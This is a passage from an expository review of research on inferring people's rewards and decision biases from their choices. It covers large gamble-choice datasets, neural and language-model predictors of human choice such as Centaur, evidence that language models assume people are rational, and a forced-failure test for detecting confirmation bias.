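Choices between gambles suit this plan because they leave out most of the other unknowns. The payoffs and probabilities are usually on the screen, so participants don't have to plan ahead or guess what an action will do. A computer can also generate thousands of different problems.

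Participants' goals are less certain than they seem. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) paid people $0.75 plus 10% of one randomly selected payoff. If that payoff was negative, the bonus was zero, so nobody could lose money.

Suppose a participant can take $10 for sure or an even chance of winning or losing $50. The gamble's stated payoffs average $0, so the sure $10 looks better. But if the computer selects this problem, the sure option adds $1 to the participant's bonus and the gamble adds $2.50 on average. A participant who gambles may therefore be maximising their earnings, but a researcher who treats the stated payoffs as the reward would record the choice as a mistake.

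### Networks trained on human choices

Bourgin and colleagues collected 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems, with about 16 people per problem. Earlier datasets had fewer than 300 problems, too few for a network to learn from. On one of these smaller datasets, a standard network predicted the share of people choosing an option with a root-mean-square error of 27 percentage points, compared with 10 for a psychological model called BEAST. BEAST adds several human tendencies to the average payoff, such as expecting the worst outcome or treating all outcomes as equally likely.

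The researchers combined the two approaches. They used BEAST to answer about 100,000 invented problems, trained a network to copy its answers, and then adjusted the network to fit real choices. This reduced the error to 7 points. On their own larger dataset, the benefit of starting from BEAST depended on how much human data the network had:

| Human data used for training | Error starting from BEAST | Error starting from scratch |
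|---|---|---|
| About 100 problems | 13 points | 20 points |
| About 10,400 problems | 9.7 points | 9.7 points |

Assuming a theory of human error therefore helps when data are scarce, but a network trained on enough human choices with known payoffs doesn't need one.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 of these problems to compare theories. They began with networks that had to follow a classic formula:

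P(A) ∝ exp( α Σ u(xᵢ) w(pᵢ) )

Here xᵢ and pᵢ are the payoffs and probabilities of gamble A, and the network learns the curves u and w. The model is expected utility theory if w is a straight line, and a form of prospect theory if w can bend. In other networks, the value of one gamble could depend on the other gamble. The table shows how often each network predicted the option that most people chose.

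| What the network can learn | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| One curve for payoffs | 81.4% |
| One curve for payoffs and one for probabilities | 82.3% |
| A mixture of two curves for each, depending on both gambles | 84.2% |
| Any function of the two gambles | 84.8% |

Adding a curve for probabilities helped less than letting each gamble affect how people see the other. A planner that values every option separately, as the Boltzmann formula does, can't represent this interaction between gambles.

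### Is the result a planner?

These networks take payoffs as input and output a choice, so they are planners if the payoffs are the reward. A researcher could use one to study a commuter who chooses between a reliable train and a bus that is usually faster but sometimes very late. The researcher would search for the dollar value of each arrival time that makes the commuter's choices most likely. This assumes that people treat lost minutes as they treat lost dollars. The networks also handle only a single choice between two options, so they don't model planning over several steps.

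The data don't determine which parts of the model belong to the planner and which belong to the reward. One of the curves in the mixture gives losses more weight than gains of the same size, and it predicts the same choices whether that extra weight is a bias or a preference. Peterson and colleagues built the separation between u and w into the network, and the data determined only the shapes of the curves. The unrestricted network predicts only the probability that people will choose one gamble over another, without assigning either gamble a value of its own.

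Both gambling studies tested predictions of choices, not inferences about unknown rewards. Their data could also be used to test such inferences. A researcher could treat the payoffs in some problems as unknown, infer them from people's choices, and compare the inferred payoffs with the real ones.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) extended this approach well beyond gambling. They described in plain English 160 psychology experiments, including tests of memory, learning and planning, in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. They then trained Llama, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the description and the person's earlier choices, and named the resulting model Centaur.

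The next table converts its scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to people's actual responses. Each specialised model comes from psychology and covers one kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
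| Familiar task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

The second and third rows are good evidence that Centaur learned more than the details of particular experiments. The last row is weaker evidence. The questions came from a law school admission test, and if they kept that test's usual five answer choices, guessing at random would score 20%.

Critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and the same method could fit data that have nothing to do with thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same outputs by entirely different processes, so matching human answers doesn't show that a system reaches them as people do.

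These objections matter more for inferring rewards than for predicting behaviour. Centaur has no separate input for the reward, which is only described in the text, for example as treasure that a player can find. A researcher could rewrite that description and look for the version that best explains someone's choices. This would give the right answer only if changing the description affected Centaur's predictions in the same way that changing the reward would affect the person's behaviour. A known mechanism would give some reason to expect this. Without one, the researcher has to test it, and Centaur's success with new stories and extra options is only indirect support.

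### Asking a language model how people err

An easier source of assumptions is an ordinary language model, which has been trained on a great deal of writing about people. A researcher could ask it which mistakes are likely in a given situation and use the answers as the prior over planners, P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann showed that somebody has to supply this prior.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested this kind of knowledge on the same gambling data. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the higher average payoff, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices. When asked about monkeys instead, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what humans had done.

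They also tested how the models infer preferences from choices. They gave the models pairs of choices between groups of sweets and asked which choice was stronger evidence that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with the ranking from a model that assumes Boltzmann rationality. People's ranking correlated at 0.98 with that model's. So people also treat others as rational in this task, even though they often choose irrationally themselves.

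This comparison used other people's inferences rather than anyone's true preferences. It also weakens the case for using human judges as a benchmark, as Evans and colleagues did. If judges assume that others are rational, a method that makes the same mistake will match their judgments. A prior from GPT-4o would likewise give more weight to the unbiased planner that the researcher was trying to replace.

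Liu and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer ones may predict people better. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 more recent models, including GPT 5.4, but studied the models' own choices rather than their predictions of people's choices. Those choices matter to researchers who use models as stand-ins for human participants. Cues such as describing a purchase as a treat instead of a routine replacement made every model choose the expensive option more often, as they do with people.

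According to the psychological theory that Sun and colleagues used, this happens because such cues make people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, close to the 25% expected by chance if each change were equally likely to go either way. The models therefore seem to reach human-like choices through a different mechanism, though this comparison depends on the theory being right about people.

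Earlier work found similar differences. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) attributes the models' human-like averages to an unusually strong response to recent events. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that every model distorted probabilities more than people did, and that some were more risk-averse than people, while others were risk-seeking. A prior based on these models' choices would therefore depend on which model the researcher picked.

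### Whether biases carry over

A bias learned from separate data helps only if people have the same bias where their rewards are unknown. Centaur's results with new stories and options suggest that some patterns carry over. The results in *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) also suggest this. Its model explains choices between lotteries as switching among a few simple rules, and a network learns which rules people tend to use in which problems. The model still had some predictive power on an independent dataset. The pattern that carries over here is how people switch between rules, which a model with a single fixed bias would miss.

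The measured strength of a bias can also vary between studies. Peterson and colleagues found that people gave too much weight to small probabilities, but much less than in most earlier studies of prospect theory. They attribute this partly to their wider range of problems. A researcher who took the strength of this bias from the classic experiments would have overcorrected for it in Peterson and colleagues' data.

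People can behave differently in different settings even when the kind of gamble is the same. A later reanalysis tested a network trained on laboratory choices against Bourgin and colleagues' online data. The network's typical error was about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems and 16 on the online data.

Much of the difference was noise. The reanalysis reduced the error to 12 points by assuming that 28% of the online participants guessed and that the log-odds of everyone else's choices were 0.62 times as large as in the laboratory. Under these assumptions, if 95% of people choose an option in the laboratory, 76% choose it online. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.62 has the same effect as lowering α in the Boltzmann formula. So the direction of people's mistakes may carry over better than the amount of noise, and it would be wise to estimate α again in each new setting.

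Differences between people are also a problem, because these datasets mostly show how people plan on average, while an assistant usually serves one person. Even after Peterson and colleagues adjusted their mixture model to individual participants, its typical error was 24 percentage points, compared with 25 for prospect theory. In *To each their own theory*, Peterson, Mancoridis and Griffiths question the usual assumption that everyone decides by the same basic process with different settings.

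The most direct test of carrying both preferences and biases over from one task to others used language models as the subjects. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted both to the models' answers in one task, then used them to predict the final round of several games, where planning ahead no longer matters. In every game, the models' choices earned more than the fitted values predicted. People may be more consistent than language models, but the result shows that a good fit in one task doesn't guarantee a good fit in another.

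The human evidence all comes from experiments. It doesn't show whether someone who misjudges a gamble on a screen will make the same mistake when choosing a job or a medical treatment.

### Forcing an option to fail

With an intervention, a researcher can identify a bias in the person and setting being studied, rather than relying on an estimate from other people or settings. The intervention works like an exclusion restriction because it changes what the person experiences without changing what they want.

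Biechy and colleagues apply this to confirmation bias, which their result on fixed misperceptions doesn't cover. The user again picks among options with unknown success rates, and sees every success correctly but often mistakes a failure for a success:

P(notices a failure) ≤ C × (1 − expected success rate)ᵖ

C and p set the strength of the bias. The more confident the user is in an option, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. Biechy and colleagues prove that a user with this bias can keep choosing a worse option forever. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

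The observer can use the same stubbornness to detect the bias, by making one option fail many times in a row and then letting the user choose freely. Suppose two users start as if they had already seen the option succeed five times and fail once, so both expect it to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, the unbiased user expects success 5/22 of the time, or 23%, and will probably switch. A biased user who mistook every failure for a success expects success 21/22 of the time, or 95%, and will probably stay.

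In simulations with these starting beliefs, 16 rounds were enough to tell the users apart with about 5% error, if both types were equally common. The proof guarantees a similar result only after 260 rounds. A gentler version, which makes the option fail only when the user picks it voluntarily, took 27 rounds but put unbiased users through about 10 forced failures instead of 16.

These results depend on several assumptions:

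- The observer knows what the user believes when the failures begin.
- The user learns and chooses by the method that the observer assumes.
- The only possibilities are an unbiased user and a user with this particular bias.
- The bias is strong. In the simulation above, a user who expected 83% success noticed a failure less than once in 3,000 times.

The test also worked in simulations with much weaker biases than the proof covers, but it eventually failed as the bias became weaker still.

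Forced failures don't help with every bias. Biechy and colleagues prove that forced failures can't distinguish an unbiased user from one who recognises all failures but misses half of the successes, because both users see a forced failure the same way. Forced successes might distinguish them, because the biased user would miss half, but the paper analyses only forced failures.

The model also assumes that the user wants only successes. Someone who keeps returning to a restaurant after 16 bad meals may have confirmation bias, or may go there to see a friend. Under this assumption, the observer would conclude that the person was biased. The intervention therefore identifies the bias only because the researcher has already fixed the reward.

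Biechy and colleagues don't recommend using the test as it stands. They say that 16 failures in a row would frustrate people and that nobody should fabricate outcomes. They propose low-stakes tests that people have agreed to. These would be more ethical, but people who know they are being tested may pay more attention to failures than they normally would. The researcher would then have to assume, once again, that a bias measured in one setting is the same in another.
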